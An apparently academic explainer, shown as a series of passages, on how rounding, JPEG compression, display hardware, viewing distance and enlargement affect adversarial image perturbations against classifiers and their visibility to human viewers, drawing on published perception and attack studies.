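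Bu and colleagues ran 20 attack tools with their default settings, then tested the results again after converting them to integers. Fourteen of the tools succeeded less often after the conversion. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the C&W attack fell from 100% success to 10%, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point at which the classifier changes its answer, fell from 100% to 23%. The iterated version of the panda method stayed at 100% because it changes pixels by whole code values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the C&W attack, predicted that rounding would degrade the result only slightly. It also describes a repair that changes one pixel at a time until the attack works again, and its reported success rates include the effect of rounding.

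An attack can stay extremely small if it accounts for rounding. Bonnet and colleagues rounded each value either up or down, using the network's gradient, which shows how its output responds to each pixel, to choose where the larger change was worth making. In one example, ordinary rounding made the network classify an attacked image of a street sign as "street sign" again. With their method, the network classified it as "doormat", and the root-mean-square change was 0.32 code values. Every altered value must change by at least 1, so at most 0.32², or about 10%, of the values changed. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the gradient to choose the direction of rounding.

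Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, put the rounding inside the attack, so that later steps could compensate for earlier rounding errors. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and every version succeeded every time:

| When the attack rounds | Average L2 norm (0-to-1 scale) | Equivalent root-mean-square change (code values) |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1.43 | 0.70 |
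| After each step | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| After each step, with the step length adjusted for rounding | 0.28 | 0.14 |

An 8-bit picture with a root-mean-square change of 0.14 code values has at most 2% of its values altered. Changes this small can still fool an undefended classifier, and because they are scattered and only one code value each, they would be very hard to see on almost any screen. Fooling a network trained to resist attacks takes much larger changes. For the same street sign, Bonnet and colleagues needed a root-mean-square change of 6.9 code values against a robust network, and they describe perturbations of that kind as clearly visible.

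In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attack a model's confidence while keeping its answer the same, using a budget of 8/255. They store each result as an 8-bit image before running the model on it again, so their success rates apply to images that someone could open and view.

A defender can also lower the bit depth of the model's input without changing the file. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces the input to a few levels per channel and spreads each pixel's rounding error over its neighbours, which disrupts the attack's pattern. With added blur, the defence lost at most 2 percentage points when the attacker adapted to it. A person who opens the original file still sees the full perturbation.

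### What JPEG removes

JPEG compression can erase changes of several code values. The encoder first separates each pixel's brightness from its colour. Most encoders then apply colour subsampling, which stores one colour for each block of 2 × 2 pixels. Next, the encoder describes every 8 × 8 block as a sum of wave patterns, divides the strength of each wave by a number from a table, and rounds the result. People see finer waves less well, so the table generally has larger numbers for them, and weak fine detail rounds to zero.

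Suppose an attack raises and lowers alternate columns of a flat grey of 128. The strongest wave in this pattern is about 7.25 times as strong as the change in code values. At quality 75, the default in libjpeg, the JPEG encoder divides that wave by 31. A change of ±2 gives 14.5/31, or 0.47, which rounds to zero. The weaker waves also round to zero, so the decoded block is plain grey. A change of ±4 gives 29/31, or 0.94, which rounds to 1, so the stripes survive. On the same background, stripes of ±1 also disappear completely and stripes of ±8 also survive.

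A colour pattern can vanish at a much larger budget. In the earlier magenta-and-green pattern of ±8, laid out in alternate columns, the colours cancel within each 2 × 2 block. Rounding at quality 75 then removes the remaining brightness difference of about ±1.4 code values, so no trace of this ε = 8 attack remains in the file. Photographs are less predictable because their texture already contributes to each wave. A small perturbation may push the total across a rounding boundary or have no effect.

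Classifiers partly recover for the same reason. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) found that stronger compression restored some correct answers on attacked images, but too much compression lowered accuracy again. Compression also adds artifacts, which a viewer who compares a compressed attacked picture with an uncompressed original may mistake for the attack.

### Can a person see one code value?

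Zhu and colleagues write that people generally cannot discern minor increases or decreases in pixel values. This is probably right for a typical photograph, but not for every image. Under the sRGB curve, a pattern that alternates between pixel values of 127 and 129 has a Michelson contrast of 1.7%. On a plain, well-lit background, that is more than three times the visibility threshold of about 0.5% for stripes of a few cycles per degree. A pattern that alternates between 239 and 241, around a light grey of 240, has a contrast of 0.9%, which is still above the threshold.

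Poynton's two rules of thumb give different results for whether a change of one 8-bit code value is visible. At mid-grey, this change is about 0.4 units of L*, well below his threshold of one unit, but it changes luminance by 1.7%, above his threshold of 1%. By the 1% rule, a scale covering luminances from 1 to 100 needs about 460 levels, and 8 bits provide 256. One sRGB step changes luminance by less than 1% only for greys with code values above about 226.

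Gradients in pictures and video are a reason to use the stricter rule. Suppose a clear sky darkens by ten code values across 20 degrees of the visual field. An 8-bit file stores it as flat bands about two degrees wide, with a luminance step of 1.7% at each edge in the mid-greys. Viewers often notice these edges, a fault called banding, even though no pixel is wrong by more than half a code value. Netflix developed a separate banding detector, CAMBI, because general measures of video quality tended not to detect banding.

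Banding shows that a difference of one code value can be visible, but bands are easier to see than most adversarial patterns. Bands have long, continuous edges with smooth areas beside them, whereas most adversarial patterns are irregular and lie over texture. Camera noise also hides steps, which is why video engineers often add a little noise to a smooth gradient to break up its bands.

Professional and HDR video use more bits partly to avoid these steps. Engineers at Dolby derived the PQ curve from a model of contrast sensitivity, spacing the codes so that each step stays close to the threshold of visibility from very dark scenes up to 10,000 cd/m². The following steps are for a grey of about 22 cd/m², which is mid-grey on a screen with a white of 100 cd/m²:

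| Encoding | Change in luminance per step | Michelson contrast between neighbouring codes |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit sRGB | 1.7% | 0.84% |
| 10-bit PQ | 1.1% | 0.56% |
| 10-bit sRGB | 0.4% | 0.21% |
| 12-bit PQ | 0.3% | 0.14% |

Ten-bit PQ has a peak luminance a hundred times that of the sRGB screen, yet its steps at this grey are still finer. They are close to the 0.5% threshold, and the steps of 12-bit PQ are well below it. An attacker who saved a 10-bit file could use changes a quarter the size of an 8-bit step, which would be much harder to see even on a plain background.

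### What the panel does with the bits

Many inexpensive liquid-crystal panels have only six bits, or 64 levels, per channel, so one step on the panel equals about four code values in an 8-bit image. At mid-grey, that step changes luminance by about 7%.

Most of these panels imitate the missing levels by temporal dithering, also called frame rate control. To show code value 129, a pixel might display 128 for three frames and 132 for the fourth. The eye averages the light over the four frames, and that average is almost exactly the luminance of 129. Neighbouring pixels usually switch at different moments, because a whole area switching together could flicker visibly. Manufacturers often sell such panels as 8-bit, and many monitors sold as 10-bit have 8-bit panels that use the same method.

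A simple 6-bit panel without dithering ignores the last two bits of each 8-bit code value, so it shows 124 to 127 as one level and 128 to 131 as the next. A ±1 pattern around 128 uses 127 and 129, which fall on different levels, so it appears as one full panel step, with twice its proper contrast. Around 130, the same pattern uses 129 and 131, which fall on one level, so it vanishes. Patterns of ±2, ±4 and ±8 keep their proper contrast because their two values differ by a multiple of four.

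| Panel, showing an 8-bit file | ±1 on mid-grey | ±2 | ±4 | ±8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.7% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 13.5% |
| 6-bit, no dithering | 0 or 3.4% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 13.5% |
| 6-bit, ideal temporal dithering | 1.7% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 13.5% |
| 10-bit | 1.7% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 13.5% |

A 10-bit panel makes no difference to an 8-bit file, because the panel's extra levels fall between the values the file can store. The panel helps when the file has more than 8 bits, or when software adjusts the values before they reach the screen.

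Such adjustments are common, because a colour profile may include a table that corrects the panel's curve. If a table makes a panel with an exponent of 2.4 behave like one with 2.2, and the output is 8-bit, about eight pairs of neighbouring codes above 90 merge and some steps below 90 double in size. For example, codes 130 and 131 both become 138, so an attack that raises a pixel from 130 to 131 changes nothing on the screen. The contrast of a ±1 pattern around 131 falls from 1.7% to 0.9%. A ±8 pattern changes by at most about one code value out of 16. Graphics hardware that sends 10-bit values, or dithers them, avoids most of this loss.

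A screenshot does not capture these changes, because it copies the pixel values before they reach the correction table and the panel. The panel's bit depth hardly matters for a budget of 8, but with a budget of 1, someone viewing the same file could see the intended pattern, a pattern with twice the contrast, or no pattern.

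## How does viewing distance change what can be seen?

Moving away from a screen leaves the contrast of a pattern unchanged but makes the pattern finer. How fine it becomes depends on the number of pixels per degree, meaning how many pixels fit into one degree of the viewer's visual field. If D is the distance to the screen and p is the width of one pixel in the same unit, then

pixels per degree = D × tan(1°) / p ≈ D / (57.3 × p)

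A 24-inch monitor with 1920 × 1080 pixels has a diagonal of 609.6 mm, or 2,203 pixel widths, so each pixel is 0.277 mm wide. From 600 mm away, the monitor has 600 / (57.3 × 0.277), or about 38, pixels per degree of visual angle. At twice the distance, it has about 76.

The finest stripes a screen can show are one pixel wide. One cycle then takes two pixels, so the Nyquist frequency is half the number of pixels per degree. The table gives both figures for three common screens, along with the visual angle of a 224-pixel-wide image shown at one device pixel per source pixel.

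| Screen and distance | Pixel width (mm) | Pixels per degree | Nyquist frequency (cycles per degree) | Angle filled by 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24-inch monitor, 1920 × 1080, at 60 cm | 0.277 | 38 | 19 | 5.9° |
| 27-inch monitor, 3840 × 2160 (4K), at 60 cm | 0.156 | 67 | 34 | 3.3° |
| Phone, 460 pixels per inch, at 30 cm | 0.055 | 95 | 47 | 2.4° |

The browser scaling described earlier narrows these differences. The browser draws each source pixel as 2 × 2 device pixels on the 4K monitor and 3 × 3 on the phone, so both show 32 to 34 source pixels per degree, slightly fewer than the 24-inch monitor.

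### How much contrast does a fine pattern need?

In *Visual contrast sensitivity in patients with impairment of functional independence after stroke*, contrast sensitivity peaked at 2.5 cycles per degree in both patients and healthy volunteers, at a luminance of about 40 cd/m². For finer stripes, the contrast threshold rises exponentially. Haun (2021), in *What is visible across the visual field?*, fitted a formula to earlier measurements of this rise. For grey stripes at the point of gaze, it comes to roughly

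threshold ≈ 0.002 × e^(f / 4.5)

where f is the spatial frequency in cycles per degree. The threshold therefore doubles for about every 3 cycles per degree. A further term raises it for very coarse patterns and adds about a tenth at 2 cycles per degree. Haun set the threshold at the contrast where an unbiased viewer would report the pattern on 84% of the trials that contained it.

A pattern of ±8 code values on mid-grey has a contrast of 13.5%. The table compares this contrast with the thresholds from Haun's formula and gives the stripe width on each of the three screens.

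| Cycles per degree | Stripe width in device pixels (24-inch / 27-inch / phone) | Threshold | 13.5% as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5 / 17 / 24 | 0.35% | 39 |
| 10 | 1.9 / 3.4 / 4.7 | 1.9% | 7 |
| 19 | 1 / 1.8 / 2.5 | 14% | about 1 |
| 34 | too fine to show / 1 / 1.4 | none | invisible at any contrast |

If an attack raises and lowers alternate columns by 8, the stripes' contrast is right at the visibility threshold on the 24-inch monitor at 60 cm. The stripes are invisible on the 4K monitor and finer still on the phone. Leaning in to 30 cm from the 24-inch monitor halves the stripes' frequency to 9.5 cycles per degree, where the threshold is 1.7%, so their contrast is then eight times the threshold.

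These thresholds are for plain fields, and the texture of a photograph usually raises them. In *castleCSF*, Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) combined 18 sets of such measurements into one model of contrast sensitivity. They note that predicting visible differences in a photograph also requires a model of masking, in which one pattern hides another. Haun's full model includes some masking. For example, a strong texture of fur or grass raises the threshold for a faint pattern that runs in a different direction. A very weak background pattern similar to the perturbation can make it slightly easier to detect, but most texture has far too much contrast to have this effect. A perturbation below the plain-field threshold is therefore very likely to be invisible in a photograph, while one well above it may be visible only in smooth areas such as the sky or a bare wall.

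According to *castleCSF*, sensitivity also rises with a pattern's area, up to a limit that is smaller for finer patterns. In dim light, sensitivity rises with the square root of luminance, then levels off as the light gets brighter. It levels off at a higher luminance for fine patterns than for coarse ones, so dimming a screen tends to hide the fine part of a perturbation first.

### The finest detail that people can see

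Haun's formula implies that even black and white stripes disappear at about 28 cycles per degree, or 56 pixels per degree. Display makers often treat a similar figure, 60 pixels per degree, as the limit of sight. It comes from the optician's letter chart, on which a person with 20/20 vision can make out details one sixtieth of a degree across.

A more recent measurement puts the limit much higher. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, mounted a 27-inch 4K monitor on rails and moved it between 1.1 and 2.7 metres from the viewer. This let them vary the number of pixels per degree smoothly without resizing the image in software, which would have changed the pattern itself. Eighteen people aged 13 to 46 sat in a dark room, viewed two images in turn and said which one contained stripes. The patterns had an average luminance of 100 cd/m², and the grey stripes had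 a contrast of 96%.

| Pattern | Limit at the point of gaze (pixels per degree) | Equivalent in cycles per degree | Reduction at 10° from the gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 94 | 47 | 2.3 times |
| Red-green | 89 | 44.5 | 4.9 times |
| Yellow-violet | 53 | 26.5 | 4.8 times |

These are averages, and some people could see grey stripes at up to 120 pixels per degree. Twelve of the same viewers also compared sharp text with slightly coarser versions, and their limits were close to those for the grey stripes. The phone in the first table, at 95 pixels per degree, is therefore about as fine as an average person can see, and the 4K monitor at 60 cm is coarser than that.

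The result for red-green patterns looks surprising because people are usually thought to see colour much less sharply than lightness. Ashraf and colleagues did not match the brightness of the colours for each viewer, so some people may have detected slight differences in lightness. *castleCSF* cites an older study that isolated red-green vision and found a limit of about 12 cycles per degree. The figure from Ashraf and colleagues is arguably more useful for adversarial images, since attacks do not match the brightness of their colours for each viewer either. The magenta-and-green pattern described earlier has a luminance contrast of 5.8%, so viewers could detect its light and dark parts even when the colours are too fine to see.

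Ashraf and colleagues offer several reasons why their limits are higher than most earlier ones. Their viewers used both eyes, which together see finer detail than one eye alone. The viewers only had to detect the stripes, whereas some earlier studies asked people to identify a letter or a direction of movement. Most of the viewers were young, and eyesight worsens with age.

The difference matters for fine perturbations. If the threshold rises exponentially from Haun's 0.35% at 2 cycles per degree to 96% at the new limit of 47, it would be about 1% at 10 cycles per degree, 3% at 19 and 19% at 34. The ±8 columns on the 24-inch monitor, which Haun's formula puts at the threshold, would then have more than four times the contrast required to see them. On the 4K monitor they would still be slightly below the threshold. However, the sharp edges of pixel stripes make them a little easier to see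 than the smooth waves in Haun's formula, and a person with very good eyesight might just detect them. On the phone they would remain invisible to most people.

### What happens when a viewer steps back?

On the 24-inch monitor, the ±8 columns disappear at about 60 cm by Haun's formula, or at about 1 metre if the threshold follows the higher limit. An average viewer could see black and white columns on the same screen from up to about 1.5 metres away. People ordinarily use or glance at monitors from all of these distances, so a report that such a pattern is invisible is hard to interpret without the viewing distance.

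Stepping back can also make a pattern easier to see, because it shifts every part of a perturbation towards higher frequencies. *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle* calls the range of patterns that a person can detect the "window of visibility". As the viewer moves away, fine grain leaves this window, while very broad, soft shading moves towards the frequencies to which people are most sensitive.

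Suppose an attack adds soft light and dark bands to a large picture, and each pair of bands spans 4 degrees when viewed from 60 cm, a frequency of 0.25 cycles per degree. From 2.4 metres, each pair spans 1 degree, so the frequency rises to 1 cycle per degree. By Haun's formula, the contrast needed to see the bands falls by roughly half. A viewer might therefore miss them at a desk but notice them from across the room.

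The real gain would probably be smaller, because the whole picture shrinks as the viewer moves away. Most contrast sensitivity curves compare patterns of the same angular size, so the coarse patterns contain fewer stripes. Stepping back keeps the number of stripes the same, and in *castleCSF* sensitivity to coarse patterns falls less when that number is fixed. The bands must also have soft edges, because a sharp edge contains fine detail as well as coarse, and people can detect it with close to their best sensitivity from any reasonable distance.

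Irregular noise behaves differently from both stripes and soft bands. Suppose an attack moves each pixel of a mid-grey wall up or down by 8 code values at random. When the pixels are too fine to see individually, the eye averages neighbouring ones, but the changes rarely cancel exactly, so the average over a block of n × n pixels typically differs from the original grey by 8/n code values. On the phone at 30 cm, a light or dark stripe at 2 cycles per degree is about 24 pixels wide. A 24 × 24 block would typically differ by a third of a code value, a contrast of about 0.6%. This is above the 0.35% threshold for stripes at that frequency, although thresholds for irregular patterns may differ.

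Random noise could therefore leave a faint mottling on a plain wall even at a distance where single-pixel stripes with the same ε had disappeared. Doubling the distance would halve the contrast of this mottling at any given frequency. Real attacks are not random, and their visibility from a distance depends partly on how similarly they change neighbouring pixels.

### What happens away from the point of gaze?

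People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. The light-sensitive cells that serve daylight vision are packed most densely at the centre of the retina. Further out they are sparser, and the nerve cells that carry their signals to the brain each combine the light from a larger area. Haun represents this loss by multiplying the exponent in the threshold formula by

1 + E / 6.2

where E is the angle from the point of gaze in degrees. At 6.2 degrees the exponent is twice as large. The threshold for stripes at 10 cycles per degree rises from 1.9% to 17%, so the ±8 pattern disappears. At 2 cycles per degree the threshold rises only from about 0.35% to 0.55%, and the same pattern remains easy to see.

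The loss varies between people. Ashraf and colleagues found a typical limit of 22 pixels per degree for grey stripes 20 degrees from the gaze, but estimated that one person in twenty could see 35 or more. Outside the centre of vision, the eye's lens also passes some detail that the retina is too coarse to sample correctly. *Noise-based Enhancement for Foveated Rendering* (2022) describes how such detail can cause aliasing, in which a pattern too fine to make out appears as a false, distorted one. A person may then notice that something is there without being able to say what it looks like.

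Viewers see less detail away from where they are looking, but this matters little if they can move their eyes, because they can look directly at any suspicious part of a picture. It matters most when the picture is large and appears only briefly. On the 24-inch monitor at 60 cm, every point of a 224-pixel picture lies within about 4 degrees of its centre.

### An attack designed for a viewer 61 cm away

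Elsayed and colleagues made viewing distance part of their attack when they tested whether images made to fool neural networks could also mislead people. An attack computed on an ordinary network might rely on fine detail at the edges of the picture that a person looking at the centre could not see. They therefore placed a "retinal layer" in front of the networks, which blurred each part of the image according to its angle from the point of gaze.

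The layer works from the viewer's distance, d, and the position of each pixel on the screen, c, measured in metres from the centre. The paper gives five formulas:

1. θ = arctan(|c| / d)
2. r_angle = min(αθ, β)
3. r_screen = r_angle × (1 + tan² θ)
4. r_pixel = r_screen × pixels per metre
5. f = π / r_pixel

Formula 1 gives the angle between the pixel and the point of gaze. Formula 2 gives the smallest gap the eye can resolve at that angle. Formulas 3 and 4 convert the gap to a distance on the screen and then to a number of pixels. Formula 5 gives the finest spatial frequency the layer should let through, and the layer removes most of the detail above that frequency.

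Formulas 3 and 5 have the wrong units as printed. Formula 3 is supposed to give metres, but it contains only angles. It needs a factor of d, because a given angle covers more of a distant screen than of a near one. Formula 5 is supposed to give cycles per pixel, but π / r_pixel is in radians per pixel. A cycle is 2π radians, so the formula should be 1 / (2 × r_pixel).

An example shows the size of the corrections. The picture was 15.24 cm wide, so the middle of its left or right edge was 7.62 cm from the centre, an angle of 7.1 degrees at a viewing distance of 61 cm. If the eye can resolve a gap of 0.1 degrees (0.00175 radians) there, the corrected formula 3 gives 0.61 m × 0.00175 × 1.016, or 1.08 mm. The picture was 256 pixels wide, or 1,680 pixels per metre, so the gap is 1.8 pixels. The finest frequency to keep is then 0.28 cycles per pixel, a little over half the Nyquist frequency of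 0.5.

The mistakes may exist only in the printed formulas. If the program also contained the mistake in formula 3, it made the gap 1.6 times too wide and blurred the picture too much. If it treated the result of formula 5 as cycles per pixel, it allowed frequencies 6.3 times too high and blurred the picture too little. The paper also gives no values for α and β, so a reader cannot reconstruct the exact blur.

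In Formula 2, the smallest resolvable gap is zero at the centre, where θ is zero, so the layer does not blur the centre at all. The constant β only limits the blur further out. This simplification probably did no harm in this experiment, because the picture had about 18 source pixels per degree. Its finest stripes were therefore at about 9 cycles per degree, well within what people can see at the point of gaze.

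The layer stores several copies of the picture, blurred to different degrees, and mixes them to give each pixel the right amount of blur. Because every step is a smooth calculation, the attack can calculate how changing the original picture would affect the networks' outputs after blurring. It therefore gains little from adding detail that the blur would remove.

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, hoping that a perturbation that fooled many networks would also work on people. The attack changed pixels in steps of 2 code values, up to a maximum change of 32. The goal was to make the networks classify a dog as a cat, a spider as a snake or broccoli as cabbage, or the reverse. For the main test, they kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks. These pictures also fooled two networks not used in the attack 57% to 89% of the time.

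Elsayed and colleagues chose the perturbation budget so that people would notice the change but still recognise the original object if they had enough time. On mid-grey, a pattern of ±32 has a contrast of about 50%, more than thirty times Haun's threshold at 9 cycles per degree.

### What the viewers chose

Thirty-eight participants sat in fixed chairs 61 cm from the screen in a dimly lit room. They looked at a cross in the centre of the screen for half a second to a second, and then a picture spanning 14.2 degrees of visual angle appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, for 20 milliseconds each, to interrupt further processing of the picture. Participants then pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture, for example as "cat" or "dog". The short exposure caused mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect of the attack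 could show up as extra mistakes.

Any visible noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so a drop in accuracy alone would not show that the attack had misled people. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also tested pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down version had the same size and texture but no longer matched the picture, and it had almost no effect on the networks. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis, puts the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points.

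Most people showed the effect, but not all. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on those with the inverted perturbation, as were 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage.

Another test, with a budget of 40, used pictures for which both answers were wrong. For example, a participant might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that the attack had altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. In all three groups, people chose the attack's target more often than chance, with the strongest effect for spiders and snakes. Poorer picture quality alone cannot easily explain this, since it would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

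Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retinal layer was important to the effect. Their evidence was a single picture of a cat, which looked less like a dog when they removed the layer from the attack. They did not compare people's responses with and without the layer.

Veerabadran and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, also tested whether time pressure was necessary. When people could look at the cat and dog pictures for as long as they liked, they still misidentified 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9% of those with the inverted perturbation. This suggests the attack may have worked partly by covering up important features, as well as by adding features of the other animal.

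### Smaller changes on unknown screens

The newer experiments used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16, which are much closer to those in ordinary tests of classifiers. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The pictures stayed on the screen until the person answered. Nearly 400 people took part in each of the three main experiments, online and on their own computers.

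In one experiment, an attack altered one copy of an unrelated photograph towards "cat" and another copy towards "truck". Participants had to pick the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. A preference for the sharper or less noisy copy could not produce the predicted pattern of choices, because it would lead to the same answer in both tasks.

With a budget of 2, people chose the copy that the attack predicted on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. This effect was very small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the budget. A neural network that the attack had not been designed for made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials.

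The researchers could not control the participants' screens, distances or viewing angles, so they tried to make the perturbations work under many conditions. At each step of the attack, the program randomly rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees, shifted it by up to a quarter of its width, and shrank it to between half and full size. Shrinking a picture to half size has the same effect on its visual angle as doubling the viewing distance, so the attack favored patterns that would still work at the greater distance.

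The range may not have covered all the participants. At 60 cm, a picture 256 pixels wide fills about 7 degrees on the 24-inch monitor but less than 4 degrees on the 4K monitor if the browser does not enlarge it, so the angle differs by almost a factor of two even at the same viewing distance. Random resizing also trains the perturbation to affect networks at different image sizes, which does not guarantee that a person can see it. The 52% is an average over viewers, some of whom may have seen the finest parts of the pattern clearly, and others faintly or not at all.

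Veerabadran and colleagues also used the retinal layer in these experiments, but found no reliably strong increase in its effect on people's choices. This weakens the earlier suspicion that the layer was important, but it does not show that distance is unimportant. An attack may already contain enough coarse structure to influence people without the blur. In the online tests, people could also look directly at every part of the picture, so a blur based on a fixed point of gaze did not match what they saw.

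Both studies measured how perturbations influenced people's choices, which are a poor guide to whether people noticed the perturbations. Someone may plainly see noise and still call the animal a dog, or may lean slightly towards "cat" without being aware of any alteration. The 52% at a budget of 2 implies that at least some participants' eyes picked up a difference between the copies. That is physically plausible, since a ±2 pattern on mid-grey has a contrast of 3.4%, about ten times the plain-field threshold at 2 cycles per degree. To find out how often people could detect the change, the researchers would have had to show an altered picture beside its original and ask which had been altered.

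## What happens when a small image is enlarged on screen?

Enlarging an image, like moving closer to it, makes each source pixel fill a larger visual angle. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image ten times is common, and it has the same effect as sitting at a tenth of the usual distance from the screen, which people rarely do. At one device pixel per source pixel, the image, which is 32 pixels wide, would be less than a centimetre across on a 24-inch monitor.

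The table compares such a picture with an ImageNet photograph, both viewed from 60 cm on that monitor. In both, an attack has raised and lowered alternate columns of a mid-grey area by 8 code values, which gives a contrast of 13.5%. The thresholds come from Haun's formula.

| Picture | Width on screen | Angle filled | Nyquist frequency (cycles per degree) | Threshold at that frequency | 13.5% as a multiple of the threshold |
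|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels, own size | 0.9 cm | 0.85° | 19 | 14% | about 1 |
| CIFAR-10, enlarged ten times | 8.9 cm | 8.5° | 1.9 | 0.35% | 39 |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels, own size | 6.2 cm | 5.9° | 19 | 14% | about 1 |

Using the higher limit of sight that Ashraf and colleagues measured, the multiple is between 4 and 5 for the two unenlarged pictures, still about a ninth of the multiple for the enlarged one.

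Repeating pixels only copies the stored values, so ε and the contrast stay the same while the spatial frequency falls to the range that people see best. The L2 norm grows tenfold if it is calculated on the enlarged pixels, because there are a hundred times as many values.

Enlargement makes only the fine part of a perturbation this much easier to see. A smooth pattern of light and dark that repeats four times across a CIFAR-10 image is already easy to see at the image's original size, where its frequency is 4.7 cycles per degree. The enlargement lowers that to 0.47 cycles per degree, where people are somewhat less sensitive to smooth patterns.

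### How the scaling method changes the pattern

The table assumes pixel repetition, also called nearest-neighbour scaling, in which every source pixel becomes a 10 × 10 block of one colour. In bilinear interpolation, each source value sits at the centre of its block and values change linearly between centres, so the point halfway between 120 and 136 becomes 128. Bicubic interpolation uses a smooth curve based on the four nearest source pixels horizontally and vertically.

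The loss from interpolation is greatest for a checkerboard whose squares are single source pixels. Suppose the pixels alternate between +a and −a around some grey. Along one row, repetition produces a square wave, with flat stretches at +a and −a. Any repeating pattern is a sum of smooth waves, and the slowest of these, the fundamental, matters most here because the others are finer and weaker. For a square wave its amplitude is

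(4/π) × a ≈ 1.27a

Bilinear interpolation produces a triangle wave, which reaches +a only at the centre of a pixel. Its fundamental has an amplitude of

(8/π²) × a ≈ 0.81a

The ratio of the two is 2/π, or 0.64. This is all that happens to vertical stripes, since they vary in only one direction. A checkerboard varies in both, so the same factor applies twice:

(2/π)² = 4/π² ≈ 0.41

Bilinear enlargement therefore leaves about 40% of the fundamental amplitude that repetition gives. For bicubic interpolation, the curve between one pixel centre and the next is a × (1 − 6t² + 4t³), where t runs from 0 to 1. Its fundamental amplitude is (96/π⁴) × a, or 0.99a. Programs differ in how sharp they make their bicubic curves, but this setting has no effect on an alternating pattern.

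| Scaling method | Single-pixel stripes | Single-pixel checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 100% | 100% |
| Bilinear | 64% | 41% |
| Bicubic | 77% | 60% |

Coarser patterns hardly suffer. Stripes four source pixels wide keep 97% of their fundamental under bilinear interpolation.

These figures are for large enlargements, and a twofold enlargement can weaken the perturbation more. With bilinear interpolation, the new pixels lie a quarter of the way from one source centre to the next, so none falls on a centre. Each takes three quarters of its value from one source pixel and a quarter from its neighbour, which reduces stripes of ±8 to ±4 and a checkerboard of ±8 to ±2.

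Bicubic interpolation can also push a change past the budget. Where a perturbation steps from a broad area at −8 to a broad area at +8, the usual bicubic curve overshoots by about 7% of the step, so the enlarged picture differs from the enlarged original by up to 9.2 code values. The perturbation still meets the budget, which applies to the file and not to the enlarged picture.

The choice of enlargement method matters more when the pattern's contrast is close to the visibility threshold. After the tenfold enlargement, a checkerboard's fundamental is two sets of diagonal waves at 2.7 cycles per degree. With changes of ±8 on mid-grey, each set has a contrast of about 11% after pixel repetition and 4.4% after bilinear interpolation. The threshold is about 0.4%, so a viewer could see the pattern on a plain background with either method. With changes of ±1, the contrast is 1.4% after repetition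 and 0.6% after interpolation. A little texture in the photograph might then hide the interpolated pattern but not the repeated one.

### Why block edges hide a picture

Pixel repetition also adds sharp edges around every block, which were in neither the original image nor the attacker's perturbation. Leon Harmon and Bela Julesz studied the effect of such edges in the early 1970s, using portraits made of squares. Harmon's *The Recognition of Faces* (1973) describes how a computer divided a photograph into 16 × 16 squares and gave each square the average brightness of its area. People saw an assembly of squares close up but a face from 30 to 40 picture widths away. Squinting or shaking the head also helped. This seems odd, because distance, squinting and head-shaking all blur a picture that has already lost most of its detail.

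Blurring helps because the squares' edges contain fine detail that does not belong to the face. An image can carry real detail only up to half as many cycles as it has squares across, and Goffaux (2016), in *Book Review*, calls the finer content that the squares add "alien". Harmon and Julesz tested which part of this added content made the face hard to see. Their block portrait of Abraham Lincoln carried real detail up to 10 cycles per picture height. When they removed everything above 40 cycles, the sharp edges disappeared, but the face became only slightly easier to see. It became much easier to see when they removed the band from 10 to 40 cycles and left the finer content in place.

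Harmon's explanation was critical-band masking, in which noise hides a pattern mainly when their frequencies are within about two octaves (a factor of four) of each other. But the added content is also strongest just above the face's own frequencies, so it might have hidden the face simply because it was strong. The researchers therefore added random noise of constant strength to a smoothly blurred picture of Lincoln with no squares. Noise next to the face's frequencies hid the face better than noise at least two octaves away.

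Morrone, Burr and Ross (1983), in *Added noise restores recognizability of coarse quantized images*, added fine noise to block portraits without weakening the squares' own fine content, and people recognised the faces better. This is hard to explain if fine detail simply masks the face, because adding more should then have made recognition worse. Morrone and colleagues proposed that the noise stops the visual system from organising the picture into blocks, which lets the face reappear. Goffaux likewise describes later work as pointing to competition between the shapes of the blocks and the face, at a later stage of vision than simple masking. Researchers agree that visible blocks hide coarse content, but still dispute the mechanism.

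A CIFAR-10 picture has twice as many squares across as Harmon's portraits, and its real detail ends at 16 cycles per picture. Enlarging it tenfold by repeating pixels adds content that begins at 1.9 cycles per degree, and the band that Harmon blamed extends to about 7.5. People see this range very well. To make the squares look as small as Harmon's did at 30 to 40 picture widths, a viewer would have to move back from 60 cm to between 1.3 and 1.8 metres. *Revealing the Concealed in Monocular and Binocular Vision* recounts that Salvador Dalí adopted the technique in 1976 and put the viewing distance in the title of a painting of his wife that, at twenty metres, "becomes a portrait of Abraham Lincoln".

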